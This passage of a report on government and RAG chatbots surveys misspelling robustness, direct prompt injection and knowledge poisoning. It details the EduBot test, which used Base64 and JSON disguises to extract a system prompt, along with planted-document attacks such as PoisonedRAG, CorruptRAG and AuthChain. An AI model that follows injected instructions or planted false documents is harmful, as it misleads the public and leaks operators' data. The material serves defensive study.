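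Most of the trouble seems to start in the retriever. On PopQA, RAG systems lost 22.5 per cent of their performance on average across all the changes, while the same language models without retrieval lost 10.8 per cent. Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They mistyped 10 or 25 per cent of the words in each question, using neighbouring keys. When they gave the language models the right documents, the models mostly handled the typos well, especially at the lower rate.

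They also found that retrievers that count shared words handled typos better than those that compare embeddings, which is surprising given how badly word counting did in the tax office example. This is probably because a typo removes only one word from the count. The remaining words are enough if the question has several informative ones, but a short question to a chatbot may have only one. The embedding retrievers did better when the researchers padded the questions with unnecessary detail.

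Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, compared embedding retrievers built on large language models with older ones built on BERT. The newer retrievers handled misspellings better, and within one family the larger models tended to be more robust. Synonyms still caused problems for nearly all the retrievers. The effect of paraphrases varied by dataset but was greatest where questions were short, as chatbot questions often are.

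Adaptive RAG, where the language model decides whether to search, has a different weakness. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to reword 600 questions. In up to 55 per cent of cases, at least one of two rewordings changed whether the model searched. A tax chatbot that skips the search may answer from its training, and so from old rules.

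One such system's accuracy on questions that required several facts fell from 63.4 to 50.6 per cent when researchers added spelling errors. But the errors were severe, with five misspellings in a sample question of about a dozen words, far more than most people make.

It's hard to say exactly how much of the 2020 weakness remains. The recent losses are generally smaller than Siri's in 2019, but the older tests used different questions and counted only those the assistant had first answered correctly. DPAEG also targeted keywords, whereas most of the recent tests placed typos at random. Someone who carefully chose which words to change could probably cause larger losses than the recent averages.

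### Homophones and look-alike characters in Chinese

All of these measurements used English questions. Most people type Chinese by entering the sound of a word and choosing characters from a list, so a typical slip is a wrong character with the right sound. The word for filing taxes, 报税 (bàoshuì), might become 抱税, which sounds the same but means nothing. Handwriting input and scanned documents can instead produce look-alikes, such as 锐 for 税. Chinese is also written without spaces between words, so a wrong character can make the program divide the sentence in the wrong place and lose the neighbouring word as well.

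*Phun-Bench* (2026) generates such errors by looking up the pronunciation of each character in a four-character idiom and replacing the character with a random one that sounds the same. It skips characters that have no homophone. The benchmark tests whether language models understand the sounds of Chinese, not whether a retriever finds the right entry. A railway or tax office could test its own chatbot by applying the same method to its stored questions.

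### Who gains from a bad match

A person who misspells his own question normally harms only himself, so an attacker gains only if he can affect another person's conversation or get past a check.

An attacker might send people a link that opens the real tax office's chatbot with a question already filled in, if the chat window allows this, or use a script that alters what they type. The victim would then see a wrong answer on a genuine government page. But an attacker who controls the question could replace it with a different one, so he does not need typos. A subtle change helps him only if the victim reads the question and has to believe it is the right one. If the chatbot returns stored answers, he is also limited to those that staff have written.

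*Attacking the Dialogue System at Smart Home* (Deng, Qin and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack in which a malicious device, rather than the user, supplies the altered text. The device poses as part of a smart-home system and sends altered dialogue to the other devices. To go unnoticed, it has to respond quickly and keep the grammar and meaning intact. On a government website, the nearest equivalent would be a compromised browser extension or page script, which could do more serious harm than misspelling a question.

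The threat is greater if the attacker can also add documents to the knowledge base. *EmoRAG* (2025) describes an attack in which an emoticon in the question steers the retriever towards planted texts. With five such texts in a database of millions of entries, the attack succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time, while questions without the emoticon worked normally. An operator who tested the chatbot with ordinary questions would therefore notice nothing. The attacker still has to plant the texts and then wait for somebody to use the emoticon, or persuade them to.

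Someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot can also use unusual spellings to get words past a filter. Yuan and colleagues warn that a slight change to a forbidden word will probably defeat filtering rules. In their tests, a widely used commercial chatbot repeated an insult they had typed in Korean.

Ordinary users who spell badly, write in a second language or type in a hurry on a phone probably lose the most. They aren't trying to attack the chatbot, and some of them may be the least able to find the answer elsewhere. Perçin and colleagues make a similar point about fairness, since how people phrase a question can reflect their education and cultural background. For most public chatbots, misspelling is therefore more a problem of quality than of security.

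That is also why an operator might use DPAEG or something like it. The operator could generate altered versions of every stored question, send them to the chatbot and count how many still get the right answer. *RARE* (2025), a robustness test for RAG systems, suggests including character errors, typos, synonyms, grammar changes and irrelevant extra information. The operator should count wrong answers separately from fallback replies, because a user who gets a fallback reply at least knows to look elsewhere.

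### Repairing the match

Spelling correction would fix only some of these failures. Yuan and colleagues propose that a chatbot that finds no answer should check the question for typos and ask the user to confirm the correction before it searches again. This would help the user who typed "deadlin" but not the one who typed "due late". Both of those words are real, and the chatbot would not run the check because it has already found what looks like a good match.

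Perçin and colleagues note that a spell checker takes extra computing time and may not know specialist terms. They say "agentic", for example, often causes false alarms. A tax office would need to add its abbreviations and the names of its forms and benefits to the dictionary. Neither team measured how many answers a spell checker would recover.

Staff can also add alternative phrasings and common misspellings to an entry. If the synonym list treats "deadlin" as "deadline", the user's question scores 1 again. This takes little work for mistakes that appear often in the chatbot's logs, but the list can't cover every mistake, since "deadline" alone can be misspelled in more than 400 ways by replacing, dropping or adding one letter or by swapping two adjacent letters.

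With a RAG system, the operator can let the retriever pass on more passages. Cao and colleagues found that typos made the older retriever 22.2 per cent less likely to include the answer in its top five passages, but only 12.0 per cent less likely to include it in its top 100. The right passage was often still on the list, but lower down. An operator would not want to give the language model 100 passages, but a second model can re-rank a long list and pass on the best few.

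Re-ranking worked fairly well in the same study. It improved retrieval by 16.6 per cent for altered questions and 7.4 per cent for the originals, and improved the final answers by 8.5 per cent for altered questions and 1.8 per cent for the originals. Results for altered questions were still worse than for the originals, and the second model adds computing time to every question.

Query expansion, in which the retriever searches with an imaginary answer written by a language model, was less successful. It improved retrieval by an average of 2.6 per cent for most kinds of altered question, but made it 11 per cent worse for questions that had been through translation. It also made retrieval 5.4 per cent worse for the original questions, so an operator whose users mostly spell well could get worse results overall.

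Another option is to train the model on altered text. Li, Ni and colleagues found that adding examples with altered passages to the training data made T5 more resistant to attack. Its accuracy on ordinary questions rose slightly as long as they made up less than 30 per cent of the data, and fell beyond that. These results are only a rough guide here, because the study altered passages rather than questions.

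The team also tried two existing defences. One replaces rare words with common synonyms, and the other hides random words during training so the model learns to manage without them. Under attack on SQuAD 1.1, T5 gave exactly the right answer 5.7 per cent of the time without a defence, 21.0 per cent with the first and 30.3 per cent with the second. An agency that buys its chatbot from a supplier may not be able to retrain it, as the second defence requires, and may find it easier to choose a newer retriever.

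Finally, the chatbot can ask users what they meant. For example, if someone asks for trains from Shanghai to Beijing, Yuan and colleagues suggest that a railway chatbot ask what time of day they want to travel. The user then has to send an extra message, and this only works if the chatbot keeps track of the conversation. The team asked one chatbot about train G7097, which had stopped running, and the chatbot found no information. When they asked when the train would run again, the chatbot asked for the train number. They typed the number again and got the same reply as before.

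A simpler version shows the stored question above the answer. The user who typed "due late" would then see that the chatbot had answered a question about penalties, and could try again.

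## Users who talk a chatbot out of its role

If a language model writes the answers, a user can tell the chatbot to forget about tax, write something rude or print its own instructions. This is called direct prompt injection, and the attacker needs only the text box to try it.

### Why the model may obey the user

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it estimates how likely every possible token is to come next, given all the text so far. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these estimates:

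P(y | s, d, u) = Π P(y_t | s, d, u, y_1 … y_(t−1))

The software joins the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the user's message into one sequence, and any token in that sequence can affect the chatbot's reply. An order in the user's message can therefore make a reply that follows it more likely, just as an order in the system prompt can.

Developers mark where the operator's instructions and the user's text begin and end. They also train models to follow the operator when the two conflict, a ranking called an instruction hierarchy. This training makes the model less likely to obey a user who contradicts the operator, but the behavior is a learned tendency and can fail. Programmers can avoid the problem in a database by sending the command and the user's text separately, but ordinary language models have no such separation.

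Operators can't simply train the model to ignore all instructions from users, because many are legitimate. A taxpayer may ask for a shorter answer, simpler words or a reply in Polish. The model has to judge which requests fit its role, and an attacker tries to make a forbidden request look permitted.

A chatbot that returns only stored answers is immune to prompt injection. Suppose someone asks the imaginary tax office's chatbot for a poem about the deadline for filing a return. If the program ignores words outside its vocabulary, such as "poem", the request matches the deadline entry perfectly and the user gets the usual date. The program uses the user's text only to calculate scores, so nothing the user types can add a sentence to the answer. The same is true of DrQA and of chatbots that only look up facts in a knowledge graph.

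Some products use a language model to interpret the question but return a stored answer. A user might push the model towards the wrong one, but would still receive only text that staff had written.

### A test of a government education chatbot

In the undated *Breaking the Black Box*, the security company SentinelOne describes an attack on a government chatbot, which it calls EduBot to hide the chatbot's identity. SentinelOne sells a product that protects AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that such attacks work.

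The testers knew that a government office used EduBot to answer residents' questions about education, and that it was meant to refuse everything else and stay polite. They did not know its system prompt or how its parts fitted together. EduBot was stateless, which usually means a chatbot treats each message as a new conversation. If so, the testers could not gradually persuade it to abandon its role over several messages.

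EduBot first refused a direct order to drop its instructions and write a rude letter to a mayor, saying that it dealt only with education. It was then cast as a hacker in a film and asked how the character would break into a registration system, but it refused to answer even for a script. SentinelOne concluded that the checks assessed what the user wanted and did not just search for forbidden words. The reply suggests that the system processed the whole request, but the model itself may have done this, not a separate check.

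Next, the testers disguised a forbidden request as schoolwork. Posing as a civics teacher, they asked for a threatening text to show pupils what not to write, and EduBot refused this too. Using Arabic as well as English did not help either.

The testers got further once they stopped asking for prose. One posed as a developer and asked EduBot for sample data in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange labelled values. The tester wanted one value to contain a web button that led to a password-stealing site, and EduBot wrote it. The testers also had EduBot convert a sentence about a student data leak into Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone can decode Base64, but a filter that looks for the word "hacked" will not find it in the encoded text.

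According to SentinelOne, the checks relied on harmful output being written in ordinary sentences. The question passed its check as a harmless programming task, and the check on the answer missed the harmful content inside the data. This explanation is plausible, but the company inferred it from the replies alone, and EduBot may not have had a separate check on its answers.

Neither reply was very dangerous in itself. The testers had supplied the link and the sentence, and could have written the button or the code without a chatbot. The button could harm other people only if a web page displayed it, and SentinelOne does not report that any did. SentinelOne also says that the Base64 reply was not a direct exploit.

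The last attack combined the two methods. The testers sent a message that looked like traffic between two computer systems, hid the real request in Base64 and asked for the reply in JSON. EduBot decoded the request, carried it out and returned what appeared to be its system prompt. According to this text, EduBot was to answer only residents of one city, give out no personal information and reply as if to a child when anyone asked how it worked.

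SentinelOne calls the text a near-verbatim reconstruction but does not say that anyone compared it with the original. The claim has some support, because when the testers asked EduBot directly how it worked, it answered in the cheerful tone of someone talking to a child, as the leaked rule required.

EduBot did not disclose any student records. When the testers asked for data on particular students, it said it did not have the data, rather than that it was not allowed to share them. SentinelOne takes this as a sign that EduBot could use only the passages its retriever found, and calls this restriction a strong defence. It is strong for student records, because no wording can extract a record the model never receives.

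SentinelOne gives the same explanation for EduBot's failure to list rude words, but it is less convincing in this case. Language models learn plenty of rude words in training, and EduBot had already written web code and Base64 that can hardly have come from documents about schools. EduBot could clearly go beyond its documents, and the students were safe because their records were stored elsewhere.

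The company says EduBot resisted standard attacks better than 80 per cent of the chatbots it tests, but gives no data. It also does not say how many attempts each method took, so readers cannot calculate an attack success rate to compare with other tests.

### The poem on America.gov

On 29 September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot it wants people to use as the main entrance to federal services. FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* reports that the chatbot draws on roughly 29,000 government websites. Joe Gebbia, the government's chief design officer, said it runs on two language models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* reported on launch day that Google had confirmed the use of Gemini.

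People soon found that the chatbot would respond to requests outside its subject. A user of the social network Bluesky asked it to play the video game Minecraft and received a long, strange poem. It was a rewritten version of the text that players see at the end of the game, with "the player" changed to "the constituent" and references to the tax authority, forms and ZIP codes added.

The US government chatbot's bureaucratic version of Minecraft's end poem looks at first like the result of a successful prompt injection. A day after the launch, Engadget's *The US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist* treated the poem as the AI's own work. The chatbot denied having written it, even when shown a PDF of the conversation, and the article concluded that the chatbot was hallucinating, lying or both.

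The developers had probably built the poem in as a joke. Pearl (2026), in *Trump's New America.gov Chatbot Seems to Drop Acid When You Tell It*, reported that everyone the news site Gizmodo asked to try the request received exactly the same text. Language models usually vary their wording between attempts, so identical replies of this length suggest a stored response. The site has other built-in jokes. It switches to a 1980s design when a visitor enters a key sequence known from old video games, and its search bar turns into a hot dog when someone types that word.

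A stored response could also explain the denial. If ordinary software recognised the request and sent the poem, the language model may have had no record of it. The PDF would not have been proof, because anyone can forge a transcript, and a chatbot that accepted every transcript a user supplied would be easier to manipulate. None of this is confirmed, since the White House did not immediately reply when Pearl asked about the poem.

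Pearl's check is useful for any surprising screenshot. If several people send the same request and get the same long reply word for word, the chatbot probably retrieved stored text. If the replies differ but all break the rules, prompt injection is more likely. If nobody else can get a similar reply, the screenshot may be forged, or it may show a rare failure or a fault that the operator has since fixed.

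### The change in its political answers

America.gov attracted more attention for contradicting President Trump, whose administration built it. When users asked on 29 September whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election, it said that official assessments had found none on a scale that changed the outcome. A day later it declined to answer the same question. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes the change, and The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* lists other examples.

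| Subject of the question | Answer on 29 September | Answer on 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread fraud in the 2020 election | None that changed the result | Declined |
| Trump's claim to have inherited the worst inflation ever | Inflation was not at a historic high | Declined in one test, contradicted the claim in another |
| People losing Medicaid and other services under Trump's 2025 budget law | 10.4 million people would lose health insurance by 2034, by an official estimate | Declined |
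| Whether the same law made the poorest poorer and the richest richer | Yes | Declined |
| Child deaths after cuts to foreign aid | 4.5 million more deaths of under-fives by 2030, citing a study | Declined |

These records show that the answers changed, but not who changed them or how. The New Republic blames the president in its headline but reports only that someone at the General Services Administration, which hosts the site's infrastructure, appears to have adjusted the chatbot. It infers this from the answers and cites no official or document. AFP said it was unclear whether the administration had altered the settings. The White House said that America.gov would "continue to be updated", which neither confirms nor denies a deliberate change.

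A change by the operator still seems the most likely explanation. The refusals said in almost the same words that the chatbot did not provide political commentary, which suggests a new line in the system prompt or a filter on the questions. Chance could explain one different answer, but is unlikely to explain so many changing in the same way overnight. Prompt injection is also a poor explanation, because a user's instructions normally affect only that user's conversation. One of the companies that supply the models might have made the change, but nothing published so far points to this.

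The new rule, whatever it was, did not work consistently. CNN's Daniel Dale found that the chatbot now refused to answer the question about inflation, but AFP reported that it still answered on the same day and cited official price data to contradict Trump. The two tests may have used different wording or taken place at different hours. A language model that has to classify political commentary without a fixed definition may also do so differently each time. The refusal about Medicaid shows how broad such a rule can be, since people might well ask a government chatbot about that public service.

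The chatbot's answers can also change without anyone altering the chatbot, because the government websites it relies on change. Gebbia said that updates to those websites would be available to America.gov immediately, FedScoop reported. In *America.gov*, written about a week after the launch, Moynihan, a professor of public policy, argues that the chatbot will become less reliable as the administration alters the websites. He gives the example of a colleague who asked whether vaccines cause autism and got no useful response, and he blames the health agency whose pages the chatbot relies on. Altered pages are a poor explanation for the refusals of 30 September, though, because the chatbot said that the subject was outside its role rather than giving different facts.

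When Moynihan queried America.gov himself, he found it basically reliable and its links credible, but it still refused to discuss some political matters. At least some of the refusals had therefore lasted beyond the first two days.

### Getting hidden text out by conversation

The exact system prompt of America.gov would show whether its operators added a rule about politics. Users can't look it up, but they may be able to get the chatbot to reveal it, as SentinelOne apparently did with EduBot.

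The model can easily repeat its system prompt, even if the operator has told it to keep the prompt secret. A filter can block any reply that contains a sentence from the prompt, but it will miss the same sentence when it is translated, summarized or encoded in Base64, unless the developers designed the filter to catch those forms too.

A user can also learn a chatbot's rules without seeing them. A user who asks about 20 subjects and notes which ones the chatbot refuses to discuss has a rough list of what its operator has forbidden. The people who compared America.gov's answers did much the same thing. An operator can hardly prevent this, because every refusal reveals something about the rules.

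The user has to check whether a leaked prompt is real, because a language model that is asked for its instructions may make up plausible ones, especially if it has few. The user can ask again in new conversations and with different wording. If the details change, the model probably invented them. Matching details suggest that the prompt is real, but they could also come from a false prompt that the developers stored as a decoy. Testers who work with the owner's permission can compare the text with the original.

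Results also depend on what a tester counts. Suppose a system prompt has ten sentences, and the chatbot reveals the meaning of eight but copies only two exactly. The tester will report that 20 per cent of the prompt leaked if counting exact copies, or 80 per cent if counting meaning. An attacker needs the exact text of a secret password, but a paraphrase is enough to reveal a rule about politics.

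Stored documents take longer to extract because the model receives only a few passages at a time. In the prototype by Wang and colleagues, for example, a reply that copied all three passages in full would reveal at most 750 characters of the documents.

An attacker can ask many questions, however. Suppose that a knowledge base has 1,000 passages, that each question retrieves three of them at random and that the model copies out all three. The share of the passages that an attacker can expect to have after n questions is:

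1 − (1 − 3/1,000)^n

| Questions asked | Share of passages obtained (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 26 |
| 500 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 95 |

The attacker's progress slows because more and more replies repeat passages he already has. Real questions do not retrieve passages at random, and some passages come up repeatedly, which slows him further. But he can also use each reply to choose a question on something new. If he never retrieved the same passage twice, he would need only 334 questions to get the whole knowledge base. With a limit of 20 questions a day, that would take 17 days, or less if he used several connections.

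A user who wants the information in a chatbot's documents may not need prompt injection. Someone who asks hundreds of ordinary questions and keeps the answers will collect much of what the documents contain, though not their exact words. A filter for suspicious instructions would not flag any single question. The operator could notice only the number of questions or how methodically they covered the subject.

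### When a leak matters

Copying the documents does no harm if they are public guidance. A tax office wants people to read its pages, and an attacker could download them from its website with far less effort. The exceptions are files staff loaded by mistake, such as drafts of rules the government has not announced. But some chatbots also use internal files, and some of those in Shanghai's shared knowledge bases may contain material that the city would not publish.

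A leaked system prompt is usually more embarrassing than dangerous. Residents might not like to learn that EduBot was instructed to answer some of their questions as if they were children. An attacker can also use the text to look for requests that the rules do not cover. The leak is serious if the prompt contains a password or the address of an internal system. The safest course is to write every system prompt on the assumption that somebody will publish it.

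At its launch, America.gov had little to leak. It searched publicly available information and did not require an account. Engadget reported that its privacy policy said it would not keep people's messages or search history. A user who talked it out of its role could embarrass the government but not obtain anyone's tax file.

This will change as the government adds services that need personal data. FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* reported in November 2026 that the project's next phase would connect the chatbot to Login.gov, the federal sign-in service. Passport applications through the site should begin in December, and most Americans should be able to apply online by the end of 2027. Mary Bati of the National Design Studio, the team that built America.gov, said the chatbot would not decide on the applications and described it as a doorway to systems that the State Department runs.

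How much a persuasive user could obtain depends on where the access check happens. If the State Department's system checks who has signed in and sends the model only that person's file, the model has no other files to reveal. This design protected the student records in the EduBot test. If the chatbot can open every file and only an instruction in its system prompt limits which one it shows, a well-disguised request might get someone else's file. The government has not said in its published plans which design it has chosen.

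The government also wants the chatbot to act for people. On 5 November Amy Gleason, who heads the US DOGE Service, a federal technology office, said that America.gov would later be able to do tasks for signed-in users, according to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*. She warned that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) with a user's login may have the same access as the user, even if the user wants it to do only a few things. She also asked how people could limit or withdraw that access.

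A user who misleads his own agent mostly puts his own affairs at risk. An instruction that someone else has hidden in a document the agent reads is more worrying, because the agent might use the user's login to carry it out.

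## Planting false documents in the knowledge base

In knowledge poisoning, an attacker gets a false document into a chatbot's knowledge base. The document can affect everyone who asks an ordinary question about its subject, whereas a user who talks a chatbot out of its role normally affects only their own conversation. The attack works on RAG systems because neither the retriever nor the language model checks whether a passage is true.

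Chatbots that return stored answers are even easier to poison. The program repeats each entry verbatim, so anyone who changes the date in an entry about a deadline changes the date that users see. RAG is harder to poison because the model usually receives several passages at once, some of which may contradict the false one, and it may also have learned the right answer in training.

### Two conditions for a planted document

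In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) describe what they call the first attack of this kind, which must meet two conditions. The retriever must select the planted document for the target question, whose answer the attacker wants to change. The language model must then give the document's claim as its answer.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, write the attacker's goal as a probability. In slightly simplified symbols, the attacker adds a set of documents to the knowledge base:

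D′ = D ∪ Γ, where Γ = {p_1, …, p_M}

He writes each document p_i so as to maximise:

P(Success(LLM(Q_i, E_k(Q_i; D′)), A_i))

D is the original corpus, the documents that the retriever searches. Γ is the injected set, with one document p_i for each of M target questions, and D′ is the corpus after the attack. Q_i is a target question and A_i is the false answer the attacker wants. E_k returns the k documents most similar to Q_i, and LLM(…) is the language model's answer based on the question and those documents. Success is true if that answer matches A_i, and P is the probability of success. The attacker controls only p_i and the choice of Q_i and A_i.

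Nobody can observe this probability directly, so researchers estimate it by counting. Their attack success rate (ASR) is:

ASR = (1/M) × Σ I(LLM(Q_i, E_k(Q_i; D′)) = A_i)

Here I is 1 if the chatbot gives the false answer to question i and 0 otherwise. Zou and colleagues allow several planted documents for each question, so Γ can have more than M members.

If the model never gives the false answer without a planted document, the probability is the product of the two conditions:

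P(success) = P(p_i is in the top k) × P(the model adopts A_i, given that p_i is in the top k)

The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but a document that only repeats the question contains no claim. A fluent false statement may mislead the model but score too low for the retriever to select it. Zou and colleagues therefore join two pieces of text, one for each condition. They also tested the pieces separately on Natural Questions, with five planted texts per question and k = 5.

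| Content of the planted texts | Share of the top five they filled (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100 | 3 |
| The false statement alone | 48 | 69 |
| Both | 96 | 97 |

On HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each require several facts, the false statement alone worked as well as the statement combined with extra text, presumably because its wording was close enough to the question. A false page about filing deadlines on a tax website might not need extra text either.

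### A worked example with five passages

Suppose the imaginary tax office now uses RAG with k = 5. A user asks, "What is the deadline for filing my return?" The right answer is 31 January, but the attacker wants the chatbot to say 31 March, so that people file late and pay penalties. Before the attack, the retriever selects these passages.

| Rank | Passage from | Similarity | Date it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
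| 1 | Filing deadlines | 0.82 | 31 January |
| 2 | Guide for new taxpayers | 0.78 | 31 January |
| 3 | Penalties | 0.71 | None |
| 4 | Paper forms | 0.66 | None |
| 5 | Payment plans | 0.60 | None |

The attacker's passages score between 0.86 and 0.90, so they rank at the top, and each one pushes the lowest-ranked passage off the list. The next table shows the resulting mix of planted and genuine passages, along with the success rates Zou and colleagues measured on Natural Questions when they varied the number of planted texts among the five.

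| Planted passages | Right date | No date | False date | Measured success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 48 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 76 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 84 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 90 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 100 |

The first three planted passages replace passages that were on the right topic but did not contain the answer. They are enough to put the false date in the majority, although all the correct passages remain. In the measurements, even one planted text succeeded almost half the time.

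Two correct passages out of five is a realistic starting point. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check the top five passages for each of 50 questions in an unpoisoned system. For most questions, fewer than three passages supported the right answer.

### Outnumbering the genuine passages

In the main PoisonedRAG tests, the attacker could add texts to the knowledge base but could not read it or query the system's language model. In the black-box version, the attacker also could not query or inspect the retriever. The attacker used GPT-4 to write each false statement, which took one to three attempts on average, and put the target question before the statement.

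The team chose 100 questions from each of three collections and planted five texts for each question. Natural Questions uses about 2.7 million passages from Wikipedia, HotpotQA uses about 5.2 million, also from Wikipedia, and MS MARCO uses 8.8 million passages from the web. The black-box attack succeeded for 88 to 99 per cent of the questions across eight language models, including GPT-4 and several small open models.

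An agency with a very large knowledge base is not much safer than an agency with a small one. Five planted texts among 2,681,468 could still work because the retriever ranks passages by their similarity to the question, so the planted texts have to outrank only the few passages on the same subject. The team also built a chatbot on 21 million Wikipedia passages, and the black-box attack still succeeded for 94 to 100 per cent of the questions.

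More elaborate systems did somewhat better. Two designs that assess the retrieved passages before using them gave the false answer 73 to 87 per cent of the time, and an agent that searched in several steps did so 52 to 72 per cent of the time.

Knowing how the retriever worked did not always help the attacker. In the white-box version, they could adjust the wording of the planted texts to get the highest possible retriever score. This got more planted texts into the top five but lowered the success rate in some tests, perhaps because the adjustments slightly damaged the meaning.

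The automatic count also slightly overstated the attack's success, because it recorded a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. In one planted text, John Williams had written the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe". GPT-4 repeated this and then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber, but the program still counted a success. When the researchers checked the Natural Questions replies by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 fell from 97 to 92 per cent.

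Planted texts sometimes also turned up in answers to other questions. A false text about the number of Death Stars in *Star Wars* came up when someone asked how many seasons a *Star Wars* television series had. An operator might discover an attack this way, but only if somebody looked at the retrieved passages.

PoisonedRAG is now mainly of historical interest. It tested models from 2023, and its five planted texts made up nearly all of the top five retrieved passages, so the models often received no genuine passage.

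### Planted orders

A planted document can also contain an instruction for the chatbot instead of a false fact, which is called indirect prompt injection. It exploits the same weakness as direct prompt injection, but the victim is the person who asks the question, who probably never sees the instruction.

*HIJACKRAG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds each planted document from three parts. The retrieval text repeats the target question so that the retriever selects the document. The hijack text draws the model away from the user's question, and the instruction text contains the attacker's order. The researchers adapted their hijack texts from a public competition in which more than 2,800 people had tried to manipulate language models.

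The researchers planted five texts per question and attacked three models with between 6 and 13 billion parameters. The texts included an instruction to print a fixed phrase, and the models printed it for 90 to 97 per cent of the questions. The attack never worked without the retrieval text, because the retriever did not select the planted documents. When only the hijack text was left out, the retriever selected nearly all of them, but the model printed the phrase only 22 or 23 per cent of the time.

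The team calls this a black-box attack, which is a loose use of the term because its published procedure uses the retriever's own similarity scores to choose the best hijack texts. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the retriever, though a close substitute may be enough. Texts prepared for one retriever succeeded 63 to 94 per cent of the time when the team tried them on another.

Printing a phrase is harmless, but Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that other instructions could make a chatbot send spam, reveal its system prompt or persuade users to give their age. They did not measure how often these would work. On a tax website, an instruction to ask every user for a tax number could do more damage than a wrong date.

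Planted instructions are easier to detect than planted false facts because they look like instructions. In a test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a detector based on a language model caught 95 per cent of planted instructions but only 10 per cent of planted false facts. A false statement about a deadline looks much like a true one, and the more recent attacks rely on that similarity.

### One document per question

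Planting five documents for every question takes a good deal of access and makes an editor more likely to notice. Newer attacks use only one. A single document cannot outnumber the genuine passages, so the attacker must word it to make the model disregard them.

In CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the planted text mentions the right answer but calls it outdated, then presents the false answer as the latest information. The attacker needs to know the right answer, which he can usually get by asking the chatbot. He does not need to see the documents or the workings of the retriever and the model.

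With one CorruptRAG text planted per question, four GPT models gave the false answer to between 84 and 98 per cent of the questions. Black-box PoisonedRAG, also limited to one text per question, succeeded on 52 to 83 per cent in the same tests. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same when the retriever passed on 30 passages, only one of them planted, instead of five.

One version of CorruptRAG uses a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite the template as ordinary prose. The second version is meant to influence the answers to related questions too. If it worked on the tax office's chatbot, a planted text about the filing deadline could also affect the answer when someone asks whether they can still file in March.

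A false document claiming that a rule has changed is particularly well suited to attacks on public services. Tax rates, fares and deadlines do change, and genuine official pages often announce that new rules have replaced old ones. An operator cannot tell the model to distrust such announcements, because the chatbot would then give outdated answers.

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called AuthChain. It first breaks the question into the things mentioned and the relations between them. It then writes a document that covers all of these and so seems to answer the whole question, while genuine passages may each cover only part. Finally, it adds a recent date and the endorsement of a suitable institution to make the document look recent and authoritative.

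The team planted one text per question in the same three collections and attacked six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The attacker had no access to the retriever or the models, and success ranged from 74 to 90 per cent. AuthChain improved on older attacks almost entirely because models accepted its claims more often once the retriever had selected the text. On Natural Questions, the retriever selected AuthChain's text for 94 per cent of the questions and PoisonedRAG's for 97 per cent, yet GPT-4 gave AuthChain's false answer to 75 per cent of the questions and PoisonedRAG's to only 51 per cent. If GPT-4 gave the false answer only when it saw the planted text, it accepted the claim in about 80 per cent of those cases for AuthChain and 53 per cent for PoisonedRAG.

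A separate test measured the effect of the endorsement. The researchers took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without documents, and changed the right answer to a wrong one in genuine documents. They added signs of authority to some of the altered documents but not others, then mixed the altered documents with correct ones in different proportions. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

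| Share of documents that were correct (%) | Success with plain false documents (%) | Success with signs of authority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.9 | 55.5 |
| 67 | 7.6 | 43.5 |
| 75 | 2.5 | 46.1 |

When three-quarters of the documents were correct, GPT-4o almost never adopted a plain false claim, but it still adopted one nearly half the time if the claim came with an invented endorsement. This is worrying for tax offices and government portals, where most genuine documents carry an authority's name and a planted document that did the same would not stand out.

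Rewording the target questions changed the attack's success rates by no more than six percentage points. Adding three rounds of related dialogue before the target question had a larger effect, reducing success with GPT-3.5 from 74–90 per cent to 54–61 per cent. The researchers suggest that the earlier dialogue may have contained evidence for the right answer. They did not test private knowledge bases with strict access controls, or specialised ones where somebody verifies the content.

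ToxicRAG, published in September 2026, combines the fake update with invented authorities. Its planted text gives the accepted answer, describes made-up events that overturned it, and says that several institutions now agree on a new one. In one example, the text says that earlier cast lists named Greg Wise as Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, but that newly catalogued contracts show the actor was Hugh Grant. The attacker tests a draft on his own language model and revises it if the model does not give the false answer.

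In each collection, Lu and colleagues planted one text for each of 100 questions. The attacker needed no information about the chatbot's retriever or model. Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters gave the false answer to 61 to 91 per cent of the questions. But the retriever searched only a small sample of each collection (115 to 127 genuine passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS MARCO), so the results do not show how well the attack would work against millions of passages.

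The researchers also state a limitation in how they counted retrieval. All 100 planted texts were in the same index, and the program recorded a hit if the retriever selected any of them, even one written for a different question. It recorded a hit for every question on Natural Questions, but this shows very little because planted texts made up almost half of the index. Five passages picked at random would have included at least one planted text about 95 per cent of the time.

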